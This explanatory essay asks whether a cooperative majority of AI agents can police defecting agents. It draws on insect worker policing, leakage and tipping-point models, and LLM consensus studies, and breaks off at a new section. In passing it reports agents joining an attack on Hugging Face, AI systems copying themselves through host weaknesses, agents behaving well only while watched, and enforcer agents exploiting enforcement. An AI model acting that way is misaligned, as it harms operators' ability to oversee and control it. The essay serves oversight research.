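# When a cooperative majority of AI agents can contain defectors

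## What it means for a majority to contain defectors

An AI agent is a running AI system that takes actions, such as editing files, sending messages or starting programs. Companies now run agents in large groups. If a thousand of them share one computer system, they also share its rules on how much processing time each may take, which files are off limits and whether an agent may start copies of itself. If a few agents begin to break those rules and benefit, the others could notice, because they work on the same machines and read the same messages. They could then block the offenders, undo their work or report them. Can they keep the rule-breakers few, and under what conditions? Biologists have long studied the same question in insect colonies and in bodies.

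Groups of this size already exist. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) relays OpenAI's account that roughly 10,000 of its agents, running at once and sharing intermediate findings, took about 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The agents then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Agents in such groups have also broken rules. In July 2026, about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched for a security test joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

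### Cooperators and defectors

A cooperator is an agent that keeps to the shared rule even when it would gain by breaking it. A defector breaks the rule and gains from doing so in a way that makes the others worse off. This excludes faulty agents, which break a rule by accident and gain nothing from it, and agents that get ahead by working better within the rules.

Biologists measure the gain and the loss as fitness, which means success at leaving copies. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) applied this measure to language models, the text-producing systems that drive most AI agents. It used models small enough to rebuild in every generation and counted only offspring that could themselves reproduce. One model produced 20 offspring, of which 14 were exact copies. Copying errors had broken the other six, so they added nothing to their parent's fitness.

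*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) defines selfishness in terms of fitness. Let z be the amount of some behaviour, w the fitness of the individual that shows it, and w′ the fitness of the others. The behaviour is selfish if, without enforcement, a small increase in z raises w and lowers w′ (dw/dz > 0 and dw′/dz < 0).

One can classify an agent as a defector by its conduct, without settling its motives. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, define cheating among cells as breaking shared rules to the cheater's advantage. They do not mean an evolved strategy, so a tumour cell can cheat without having a plan. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) classifies AI agents by conduct in an experiment where each could contribute up to 20 tokens, in groups made up of a single model, with no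 manager and no communication. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini cooperated at least 96% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. The experimenters called DeepSeek a conditional cooperator. Claude cooperated every time but contributed only ten tokens on average, so who counts as a defector depends a good deal on how much the rule requires agents to contribute.

### Leakage and containment

A population that starts with no defectors may later gain some. Leakage is the rate at which cooperators turn into defectors or produce them by accident, as living things do through mutation. Ågren and colleagues point out that microbes multiply so fast that mutation has ample opportunity to produce new cheaters, even when the cells are close kin and have little to gain from conflict.

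Containment therefore means keeping the defectors' share low and stable, which need not mean removing every defector. Suppose that one of the thousand agents turns defector each day and that the others take five days, on average, to find and stop it. The number of active defectors then holds steady at about five. If each defector also starts a copy of itself every ten days, the number settles at ten. If it starts a copy every five days, the number keeps growing, because defectors multiply as fast as the others remove them and another agent still turns defector each day.

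If L new defectors appear each day, the other agents remove a fraction r of the defectors daily, and each defector adds g copies of itself daily, the number of defectors settles at L/(r − g), provided r is larger than g. The formula assumes that r stays the same however many defectors there are, but a large minority could well overwhelm the agents that are supposed to stop it, which would lower r.

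### Two majorities in nature

In a colony of ants, bees or wasps, one or a few queens lay most of the eggs. In many species the workers can also lay eggs, which develop into males. Other workers may eat these eggs, a behavior biologists call worker policing. *Learning to get along despite struggling to get by* includes a photograph of wasps doing this.

Most cells in a body divide only within limits. Cancer cells divide beyond those limits, and the body suppresses many of them, partly through an immune system that can destroy them and partly through a self-destruct mechanism inside the cells. In both the colony and the body, the defectors come from within and live on the same resources as the other members, which makes them a closer match for the thousand agents than an outside intruder would be.

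### Policing, and what people mistake for it

Policing is action by members of a population that removes, blocks or penalises defectors among them. Biologists sometimes use the word more broadly. *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* lists meanings ranging from impartial intervention in fights among monkeys and apes to the killing of worker-laid eggs and the general repression of competition within a group. West, Griffin and Gardner warn in *Social semantics* that loose terms like this have often held back research on social behaviour.

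Ågren and colleagues prefer the word "enforcement", which they use for partner choice and reward as well as punishment. The biologists Engelhardt and Taborsky objected that such a broad term blurs the line between harming and helping. Ågren, Davies and Foster answered in a published reply that a host gets exactly the same evolutionary effect whether it feeds its useful microbes or poisons its useless ones. That is a fair answer for explaining how cooperation evolved, but it helps less with designing and running a group of AI agents, because self-restraint, refusal to deal, outside control and policing fail in different circumstances.

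Self-restraint means that a potential defector does not defect. The introduction to *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera* (the insect order of ants, bees and wasps) distinguishes it from policing with two hypothetical mutations. One makes a worker destroy the male eggs that other workers lay, and the other makes her lay none herself. Either could leave a colony in which nearly all the males are the queen's sons, so counting them would not show which mutation the colony had. But in a colony that relies on restraint alone, nothing stops a worker who lacks it from laying. Developers try to instill self-restraint when they train AI agents to follow rules, and policing matters for the agents in which that training has failed.

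The self-destruct mechanism in cells falls between the two, and Ågren and colleagues call it self-enforcement. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, wants designers to give AI agents the same kind of programmed death. This mechanism doesn't need neighbours to watch for defection, but it has to keep working inside an agent that has otherwise gone wrong.

Refusing to deal with a defector is different again. A bumblebee that finds too little nectar leaves the plant and may not come back. Burgess recommends the equivalent to autonomous agents, which can protect themselves by backing away from a bad partner. Ågren and colleagues' formula shows what this achieves. They write the selfishness that an individual experiences as

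y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ

where zᵢ is how selfishly partner i behaves and βᵢ is how strongly the individual interacts with that partner. Take an agent that deals equally with ten others, so that every β is 1/10, and let one of the ten be a defector with z = 1 while the rest have z = 0. The agent experiences y = 0.1. If it stops dealing with the defector, that partner's β drops to zero and so does y, but only for the agent that walked away. Everybody else still has the defector to contend with. If the agent instead makes the defector stop, z itself falls to zero and all of them benefit.

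Refusal also works only if the defector needs partners. An agent that takes processing time on a shared machine does not need anyone's consent, and its neighbours cannot easily go elsewhere to avoid it.

Outside control comes from an authority that is not one of the agents, most obviously a human operator who watches the system and can shut parts of it down. Burgess contrasts outside surveillance with agents reporting on one another. Mutual reporting can work where trust is high, but a central authority may take it over, and it may turn into bullying. *Sanctions as honest signals* draws a similar distinction in human punishment, between peers who punish cheaters directly and institutions that do it for them.

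Real systems will often mix outside control with self-policing. For example, an agent may spot a defector and a person may switch it off. A reasonable test is whether the operator would still catch the defectors if all the agents stopped watching for them. If so, the control comes from outside. If the operator would catch hardly any, the population was policing itself, even if a person switched the defectors off.

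### How AI agents multiply and change

The simplest way to get another agent is to run the same model again. A model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, are stored in a file that a computer can copy without error. Training a successor is slower and less exact. Hintze compares five ways a language model could reproduce, using "genome" to mean a program that trains a new model to write out that same program.

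| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Where differences come from | Cost of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The weights, exactly | No source of difference | A file copy |
| Train a new model from a genome | The text of the genome | Errors in writing it out | Training a small model |
| Treat the weights as the genome | The weights | Changes made by a program that the weights produce | A file copy |
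| Teach a new model | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing it out | Billions of tokens of text and days of processor time |
| Copy the weights and train the copy further | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to that text | One short training run |

Hintze ran the three middle methods and only discussed the last; other researchers had already shown that an AI system can copy a weight file. Teaching is still too expensive and too unreliable for a large model to reproduce that way. But strong models can write a genome. Hintze prompted nine leading models, and five produced a genome whose offspring also reproduced.

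An exact copy of an agent has the same weights as the original, so file copying alone doesn't produce defectors from cooperators. Copying methods that make errors could, but only if the altered offspring survives and passes the alteration on. In Hintze's smallest genome, every error was fatal, because nearly any change to working code breaks it. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, and an error in a comment did persist. The word "ever" became "evs." in one offspring, and all 20 of its own offspring carried the change.

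Agents can pass on more than their weights. Two copies of one model can behave differently if they start from different instructions, and agents can give each other notes, tools and goals without any training. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes OurArk, a system that builds on this. In OurArk, an agent's code, tools, skills and policies form a "body" that its descendants can inherit, while its memories and passwords stay private and the language model remains outside the body. The paper also distinguishes between changes that an agent inherits from its direct parent and skills that it learns from its peers.

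When agents learn from their peers, a measure of fitness has to include copies made by imitation as well as by reproduction. If ten agents adopt another agent's trick for evading a limit, the trick has been copied ten times even though no agent has reproduced. Lo and Zhao's mathematical model of adaptation to a changed environment suggests how much this could matter. When inherited behaviour is fixed and only selection operates, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the individuals with the best behaviour are rare at first. That obstacle goes away when individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned. Lo and Zhao were not modelling defection, but profitable ways of breaking rules and good methods for catching rule-breakers would presumably both spread by learning too.

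It also matters who decides which agents multiply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who study AI that can evolve, distinguish a "breeder" setting, in which humans choose, from an "ecosystem" setting, in which evolution runs without human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close the ecosystem setting is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they concede that AI may be only at the first steps, but note that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. A breeder can control defectors from outside the group by refusing to run more copies of them, whereas control in an ecosystem would depend much more on the agents policing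 one another.

### Misaligned agents that do not defect

An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals other than the ones its developers or users intended. Defection describes an agent's conduct rather than its goals, so misalignment and defection can each occur without the other. A misaligned agent may follow every rule for as long as it expects others to be watching, and an agent with good goals may defect because it misread an instruction or because another agent misled it.

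Those who police AI agents judge them by their conduct. Burgess assumes that no agent can observe another's interior, and Müller and colleagues argue that even human breeders will have to judge complex systems by outward behaviour, which limits their chances of finding rare but catastrophic failures. Burgess's assumption is probably too strong for developers, who can sometimes read an agent's written reasoning, but it seems about right for one agent watching another. Any number of agents could therefore be misaligned even when few are known to defect, and if many of them stopped cooperating on the same day, the apparently small minority would turn out to be large.

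Some of the agents that police the others may also be misaligned. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that such agents in simulated environments exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to get ahead of their competitors, without being trained or prompted to.

Whether a cooperative majority can contain its defectors depends on at least five conditions. The first is the size of the minority, since policing may fail once defectors exceed a certain share of the population. The second is relatedness, which in biology measures how much more likely another individual is to share one's genes than a random member of the population is. For AI agents, shared origin and dispositions are a rough analogue. The third is the burden of monitoring, which is what cooperators give up to detect and act against defectors, including the harm done by false accusations. The fourth is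 the defector advantage, which is how much faster defectors grow or gain resources than cooperators when nobody polices them. The fifth is the speed of replication, which determines how long cooperators have to react. For example, if defectors double every three hours, one becomes 256 in a day.

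## How large a minority of defectors the majority can hold down

Because cooperators remove the defectors, the removal rate r in the formula L/(r − g) should fall as defectors spread. A small mathematical model can show how much difference this makes. Its numbers are only illustrative.

### A model in which defectors weaken the policing

Let x be the defectors' share of the population, so that the cooperators' share is 1 − x. Suppose at first that nobody polices and that defectors grow faster than cooperators by a per day. Their share then changes each day by

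dx/dt = a·x(1 − x)

The change is small when defectors are rare, because there are few of them to multiply, and when nearly all agents are defectors, because few cooperators remain to displace. If a is 0.2 and a tenth of the agents are defectors, the defectors' share rises by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 1.8 percentage points a day.

Now let the cooperators police. Suppose that a population made up almost entirely of cooperators would lower the defectors' growth by e per day, and that half as many cooperators would lower it by half as much. Policing then takes e(1 − x) away from the defectors' advantage:

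dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − e(1 − x)]

A lone defector faces the full strength of the policing. With e at 0.5, this turns its advantage of 0.2 into a disadvantage of 0.3, and its line shrinks by roughly 30% a day. The advantage and the policing balance when cooperators make up a/e of the population, which is 40%. The tipping point is therefore a defector share of 60%. Defectors die out if they start below that share, but above it too few cooperators remain to stop them from taking over.

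The last ingredient is leakage. If a fraction μ of the cooperators turns defector each day, the full equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − e(1 − x)] + μ(1 − x)

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. Both terms contain 1 − x, so one solution is x = 1, where every agent has defected. The others come from the quadratic equation ex² − (e − a)x + μ = 0:

x = [(e − a) ± √((e − a)² − 4eμ)] / 2e

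If μ is 0.01, about ten agents in a thousand turn each day, and the two solutions are about 3.5% and 56%. Defectors settle at about 3.5% if they start anywhere below 56%, which is the new tipping point. The simpler formula gives 10/(0.5 − 0.2), or 33 defectors in a thousand, instead of 35. The two results hardly differ while defectors are rare, so an operator who has only seen a population with few defectors could not tell from their number that a tipping point exists.

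If there is any leakage, the lower solution is above zero. Containment therefore usually leaves some defectors, so finding a few does not show that policing is failing.

In the model, populations following the same rules can also end in opposite states. If 50% of a population starts as defectors, their share falls back to 3.5%, but if 60% do, everyone ends up defecting. Near the tipping point, small chance events can decide the outcome. *Dynamics of collective action to conserve a large common-pool resource* (2020) reports simulations of people sharing a resource over a social network, with settings chosen so that full cooperation and full defection were both likely. About half the runs ended in each state, under identical rules.

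### Why a slow rise in leakage can end in collapse

More leakage raises the residue and lowers the tipping point, so the two move toward each other. With a and e as before:

| Leakage per day | Share at which defectors settle | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 56% |
| 2% | 7.6% | 52% |
| 3% | 13% | 47% |
| 4% | 20% | 40% |
| 4.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Above 4.5% | 100% | None |

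The two meet when the expression under the square root reaches zero, which happens at

μ = (e − a)²/4e

Here the leakage threshold is 0.09/2, or 0.045. Above it, the quadratic has no real solution, and defectors take over even if there were none on the first day. If an operator let leakage rise from 1% to 4%, the defectors' share would rise from 3.5% to 20% but remain stable. If leakage then reached 4.6%, defectors would take over the whole population.

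The collapse can start slowly. With leakage at 4.6%, the defectors' share grows by only 0.07 percentage points a day when it is at 30%, but by 1.8 points a day once it reaches 60%. Lowering leakage back to 1% after the takeover would not help, because no cooperators would be left to police the defectors. Someone from outside would have to replace at least 44% of the agents with cooperators for policing to work again.

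A majority is still not always safe. If the defectors' advantage doubled to 0.4, the highest leakage that policing could withstand would fall from 4.5% to 0.5% a day, because the formula squares the gap between e and a. If a were larger than e, policing would fail even with no leakage.

The most questionable assumption is that the strength of policing is exactly proportional to the number of cooperators. Policing would withstand a larger share of defectors if a few monitors could watch everybody, and would fail at a smaller share if defectors disabled the monitors first. The general pattern also appears in more detailed models. In *Cross-scale cooperation enables sustainable use of a common-pool resource* (2019), cooperators ostracise those who take too much, and under some conditions ostracism outweighs the gain from defecting only where cooperators are in the majority.

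Defectors may not take over as completely as the table suggests. The 2019 model can settle at a large majority of defectors with some cooperators left. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) analyses equations from the same family as those above. With mutation and no outside rewards or penalties, its population settles at a mixture in which defectors outnumber cooperators. The illustrative model ends at 100% defectors because its cooperators can turn into defectors but never the reverse.

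### The one-third limit

A different limit applies in computer engineering, where a system can cope with faulty members only if they make up less than a third of it. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. For the loyal generals to agree despite m traitors, there must be at least 3m + 1 generals in total.

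One traitor among three generals can keep the loyal ones from reaching agreement. A commander orders one of two lieutenants to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, because the messages are the same in both cases. With a third lieutenant, they can settle the matter by majority. If the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge, they can tolerate any number of traitors.

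In the Byzantine generals problem, the loyal generals try to agree despite the traitors without removing them, and the number of traitors does not grow. In principle, a thousand agents could therefore reach agreement even if 333 of them were traitors, provided that number stayed fixed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues, however, that the compromised share can grow in deployed systems, for instance when one agent infects others with malicious instructions.

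Either of the two limits can be the stricter one. In the illustrative model with 1% leakage, policing reduces defectors from 40% of the population, which is above the one-third limit, to 3.5%. With 5% leakage, policing fails to contain defectors even when the population starts with none.

The one-third limit does matter if the agents have to agree on whom to block. Even then, staying under it guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and language models left to themselves may not follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of four to sixteen agents, none of them malicious, to settle on a number between 0 and 50. The groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. For the better of the two models, mentioning that there might be malicious agents cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added malicious agents, the groups mostly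 ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad value.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports a similar test with two adversaries among 17 agents, well inside the limit. The other agents agreed in one trial out of ten, but in all ten when a filter first discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals. The adversaries were instructed to push toward the extremes, which the filter removes, so a subtler adversary could do better. Both studies also used small models, and stronger models would probably agree more often.

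### Committed minorities

Researchers have found tipping points in populations of language-model agents, but mostly for conventions rather than rule-breaking. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested groups of 24 agents, or 48 for one model, with every agent in a group using the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last few encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

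Once a population had settled on one of two names, the experimenters introduced committed agents, which always gave the other name regardless of what their partners did. The whole population switched to that name if the number of committed agents exceeded a critical level, and otherwise stayed mixed. The critical share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. Groups of people in a comparable laboratory experiment switched at about 25%. With Llama 3.1, the population abandoned the weaker of the two names without any committed agents. For most models, the experimenters counted only switches within 30 rounds, so smaller committed groups might have succeeded given more time.

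These agents may have learned the pattern from descriptions of it in their training text. Barrie and Törnberg argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the results would look the same if the models' training text had included such experiments. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the collective preference differ between models, which memorisation alone would hardly explain.

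*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested part of this by showing each agent the names in a different order. Seven of eight models still reached a convention every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. This suggests that agents do negotiate, but that a good part of their usual speed comes from shared inclinations.

Bin Tareaf also measured critical shares in eleven models, using groups of 24 and committed minorities of up to 40%. Two models switched conventions when the minority reached 20%, and five switched at 30% or 40%. Two never switched, and two formed no convention to overturn. Details that should not matter sometimes changed the results. For example, one model stopped forming conventions when its description of itself came as a table instead of a sentence.

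No single critical share holds for AI agents in general. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a committed 3% could move a population of DeepSeek agents from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Some changes that no minority could force directly were possible through a third word, but this was rare.

The critical share also depends on where the committed agents sit in the network. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents that could each interact only with certain others, using response patterns taken from four language models. In the most uneven network, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had few connections. Earlier experiments let every agent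 meet every other, which for most of the models made the population look harder to overturn than it was in a network.

The closest parallel to the collapse in the illustrative model comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They showed each agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed the same S-shaped curve:

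P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the lead of the first opinion over the second, β is the strength of the pull toward the majority, and h is the model's own bias. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, the population has two stable states and can stay in the one its members would not have chosen from an even start.

De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones in a dispute about gender. The ordinary agents kept the new opinion after the stubborn ones were removed. In a dispute about renewable energy, where the bias was stronger, the population returned to its old view once the researchers removed the stubborn agents, even though they had added 225. For some pairs of opinions, fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough to switch the population. The switch is mathematically the same kind as the one at 4.5% leakage, where a stable state and a tipping point meet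 and both disappear.

### Adopting a convention is not defecting

These critical shares cannot replace the 56% in the model, because they come from a game with different incentives. In the naming game, neither name earns more points than the other, and an agent that switches alone loses points. Given the rewards of 100 and −50, an agent gains by switching only once more than half of its partners use the new name. A defector, by contrast, gains while the others keep to the rule.

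Flint and colleagues also kept the number of committed agents fixed throughout each trial, so the group won by changing what other agents expected rather than by multiplying. Nobody policed the committed agents, since their partners could not identify or remove them. The experiments therefore show that a small group can change how a large population of AI agents behaves, and that the change can outlast the group, but they do not show how many defectors a population can contain when it tries to.

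They may tell us more about the policing itself. If agents report offenders partly because the others do, then reporting is a convention, and a committed minority that never reports could perhaps end it. In the model, this would lower e for the whole population even if the defectors were still below the tipping point.

### When deviation pays and the group punishes it

*Modeling the Evolution of Collective Synchrony* (Amichay, Gong and Abrams, 2025) presents a model of fireflies that includes both things the naming game lacks. The males of some species flash in unison, which may attract females from farther away, but a male who flashes with all the others is hard to notice. The model treats any male who flashes slightly early or late as a cheater. He benefits from the common signal and is easier to notice, but he weakens the signal.

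The simplest version has two types and no policing. Cooperators aim to flash together, and cheaters aim to be off by an angle α, where 360° is a full cycle between flashes. The group stays synchronised only while the cheaters' share is below

1/(1 − cos α)

Cheaters who are half a cycle off can make up at most 50% of the group. When they are a third of a cycle off, the limit is 67%, and when they are a quarter of a cycle off or less, there is no limit. In groups that survive, the two types end up equally common because the rarer type stands out more.

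In a second version, the offset could take any value and mutated slightly in a tenth of the offspring. Without policing, every male was under pressure to stray further, and the population lost its synchrony and died out. Amichay and colleagues then tried several forms of policing that each reduced the success of males who strayed too far. When the penalty applied only to late flashing, the population drifted toward flashing early until synchrony broke down, and it also died out. When early and late flashing carried the same penalty, the population split into two stable clusters. A penalty strong enough to cancel any gain from straying kept the population together.

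Even strict policing can fail if it covers only some of the ways to cheat. A group of AI agents that punished excessive use of processing time but ignored unauthorised copying might drift toward copying.

Survival also depended on the starting population. Under the approximate condition that Amichay and colleagues derive, the average offset at the start must be less than a quarter of a cycle, and the two offsets that do best under the policing must lie less than half a cycle apart. A population that starts with too large an average offset dies even under policing that would have preserved a more cooperative one. In the illustrative model, policing fails because defectors thin out the agents that do it. The penalties for fireflies stay the same however many of them cheat, but a group that begins with too little synchrony has no common signal for the policing to protect.

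## Relatedness and policing among bees, wasps and ants

In the illustrative model, cooperators police by assumption. Policing in insect colonies needs an explanation, because a worker spends time and energy searching the comb for other workers' eggs. The habit can spread only if the genes behind it leave more copies than the genes for ignoring the eggs. Biologists explain it by kinship and colony productivity, but they still disagree about how much each accounts for.

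### Hamilton's rule and fatherless sons

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours an act that costs the actor offspring and gives somebody else more of them. It does so if

rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the actor loses, B is the number the other individual gains, and r is the relatedness between the two. Suppose that a worker bee gives up one son so that a full sister can raise two extra sons. Full sisters have a relatedness of 0.75, so rB is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1. Half-sisters have a relatedness of 0.25, so rB is only 0.5, and selection would work against the same sacrifice. The bee need not know any of this, since the rule only counts copies of genes. Biologists use the term inclusive fitness for an individual's own reproduction plus its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness.

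Both figures follow from how sex is determined in ants, bees and wasps. A fertilised egg, with one set of genes from each parent, becomes a female, while an unfertilised egg becomes a male, which has no father and only one set of genes. Workers in most species cannot mate, so their eggs produce only males.

A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that he shares a given copy of one of her genes.

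| Male | How the copy could reach him | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Her own son | She passes on one of her two copies | 0.5 |
| The queen's son (her brother) | It came from the queen (½), who also gave it to him (½) | 0.25 |
| A full sister's son | The sister has it (¾) and passes it on (½) | 0.375 |
| A half-sister's son | The half-sister has it (¼) and passes it on (½) | 0.125 |

A full sister has the copy with probability ¾ because a father has only one set of genes to pass on. If the copy came from him, all his daughters have it, and if it came from the queen, each has it with probability ½. A half-sister has a different father, so she can share only genes that came from the queen.

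### The number of males a queen mates with

A worker gains most from rearing her own sons, so kinship gives her a reason to defect. It may also give her a reason to stop the others. If the queen has mated with n males who each father an equal share of her daughters, another worker is a full sister with probability 1/n and a half-sister otherwise. Average relatedness to other workers' sons is then

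(1/n) × 0.375 + (1 − 1/n) × 0.125 = 0.125 + 0.25/n

When a worker eats another worker's egg and the colony rears a son of the queen instead, a nephew related to her by this average is replaced by a brother related to her by 0.25.

| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Effect of the swap on the worker's genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | Loss |
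| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Gain |

On relatedness alone, selection therefore favours worker policing when n is greater than 2. Starr suggested this in 1984, and Ratnieks supported it with a genetic model in 1988. When the males father unequal shares of the daughters, biologists use an effective number of mates, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. A queen whose two mates father 80% and 20% of her daughters has about 1.5 effective mates. The queen gains from eating workers' eggs however often she has mated, because her relatedness is 0.5 to her sons and 0.25 to her grandsons.

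### Removing eggs

Researchers predicted worker policing before they discovered it. Honeybees were the obvious place to look, because their queens mate with 10 to 20 males and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher reported in *Worker policing* that honeybee workers discriminate strongly against eggs that other workers have laid. They collected such eggs from colonies without a queen, put them in a comb next to queen-laid eggs, and gave the comb to a colony that had a queen. Fewer than one in a hundred of the worker-laid eggs survived to develop.

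Later experiments ruled out the possibility that the workers were only clearing out dead eggs, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*. Honeybees leave dead eggs alone if the queen laid them. Worker-laid eggs are also generally viable, since colonies that have lost their queen rear large numbers of workers' sons.

Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, studied how often workers lay in an undisturbed colony, which experiments with introduced eggs cannot show. The study used full-sized colonies in which the queen carried an uncommon form of an enzyme, so an egg with a different form had to be a worker's. Eight of the 413 male eggs collected at two-hour intervals were certainly from workers, compared with four of the 1,549 collected after a night in the hive. Test eggs disappeared at a rate that would halve their number about every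 27 minutes. After correcting for eggs already eaten and for workers whose enzyme matched the queen's, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs. This estimate is based on only twelve worker eggs, and anything from about 4% to 14% would fit the data.

The method gave results in wasps that were equally clear but fit the kinship argument less well. *Inclusive fitness theory* (Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster, 2001) describes trials with the common wasp in which 4 of 120 worker-laid eggs remained after an hour, compared with 106 of 120 queen-laid eggs. After 16 hours, the workers had removed all the worker-laid eggs but left 80 of the queen-laid ones. Yet common wasp queens have an effective mating number of about 1.9, which makes workers very slightly more related to each other's sons than to the queen's, so they have practically no kinship-based reason to police.

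Relatedness does not explain policing as easily in European hornets. Their queens have an effective mating number of only 1.1, so a worker's relatedness is about 0.35 to worker-laid eggs and 0.25 to queen-laid ones. On relatedness alone, she should spare the worker-laid eggs and replace the queen-laid ones. Hornet workers nevertheless removed 78 of 79 worker-laid eggs within 16 hours and left 46 of 72 queen-laid ones. In colonies without a queen, they reversed their preference, and 36 of 44 worker-laid eggs survived but only 20 of 41 queen-laid ones. Ratnieks and colleagues suggest that a queen-laid egg in such a colony can only come from an unrelated intruder, but they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

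### A wasp with both kinds of colony

Species differ in many ways besides how often their queens mate, so a better test would compare colonies of one species, some with singly mated queens and others with multiply mated ones. The Saxon wasp, *Dolichovespula saxonica*, has both kinds of colony, and Foster and Ratnieks published a study of nine colonies in 2000. The more males the queen had mated with, the fewer of the colony's adult and pupal males were workers' sons.

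Researchers had kept four of the colonies in glass-sided boxes and watched who laid eggs. Workers laid a large share of the male eggs in all four. In the colony whose queen had mated once, the workers' share was the same among adult males as among male eggs. In the three colonies whose queens had mated more than once, it was significantly lower among adult males, as would be expected if workers ate each other's eggs only in those colonies.

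The best evidence that workers adjust their policing to kinship did not hold up when other researchers repeated the test. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, collected 23 Saxon wasp colonies in Denmark, 11 of which still had a queen. They found no correlation between relatedness and the proportion of workers' sons. Two of the three colonies with singly mated queens had no workers' sons at all, although kinship should have favoured them there.

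The share of males that were workers' sons did vary with how complete the nest was and the size of the cells the males grew up in. Workers' sons made up an average of 57% of the males in small cells and 10% of those in large ones. In the three least complete nests, 8% or fewer of the males in small cells were workers' sons, while in the other eight the figure ranged from 49% to 100%. The wasps also seem to lack the information they would need to tell how often their queen had mated. Bonckaert and colleagues measured the waxy chemicals on the workers' bodies, by which insects recognise one another, and found that these did not vary more in colonies whose queen had mated more often. The two populations may differ, but the earlier result could easily have come from sampling nests at different stages.

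### Comparing species

A worker who cannot tell how often her own queen has mated could still have inherited a tendency to police that suits how often queens of her species mate on average. Two large comparisons between species tested for this and gave different results.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, gathered genetic data on 50 species and controlled for similarities between closely related species. They found no significant link between relatedness and the proportion of males that were workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more related to each other's sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those they produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that policing exists mainly because unchecked laying makes a colony less productive.

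Wenseleers and Ratnieks then compared a larger set of 90 species. Workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of adult males in species where workers were more related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more related to each other's. Across 48 species, worker policing was also more common in the first group. Both results held after they controlled for shared ancestry. But 14% is low for species in which workers have no kinship reason to stop one another from reproducing, so something else must be limiting how many sons they produce.

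In *Evolution of worker policing*, Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016) report policing in every species studied for it whose queens mate with several males, and in about a fifth of those whose queens mate once. They also warn that researchers often infer policing from the absence of workers' sons, which self-restraint could equally explain. Direct observation is rare, but Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks watched both the queen and the workers police in undisturbed colonies, as they describe in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*.

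At least one multiply mated species may be an exception to the pattern. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports a colony whose queen had an effective mating number of 3.5 and in which 12 of 18 males were workers' sons. The nests are large, with many small chambers that each hold only a few workers, so some workers may lay eggs where no others will find them. However, only two of the sampled colonies had produced males.

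### Why most workers do not try

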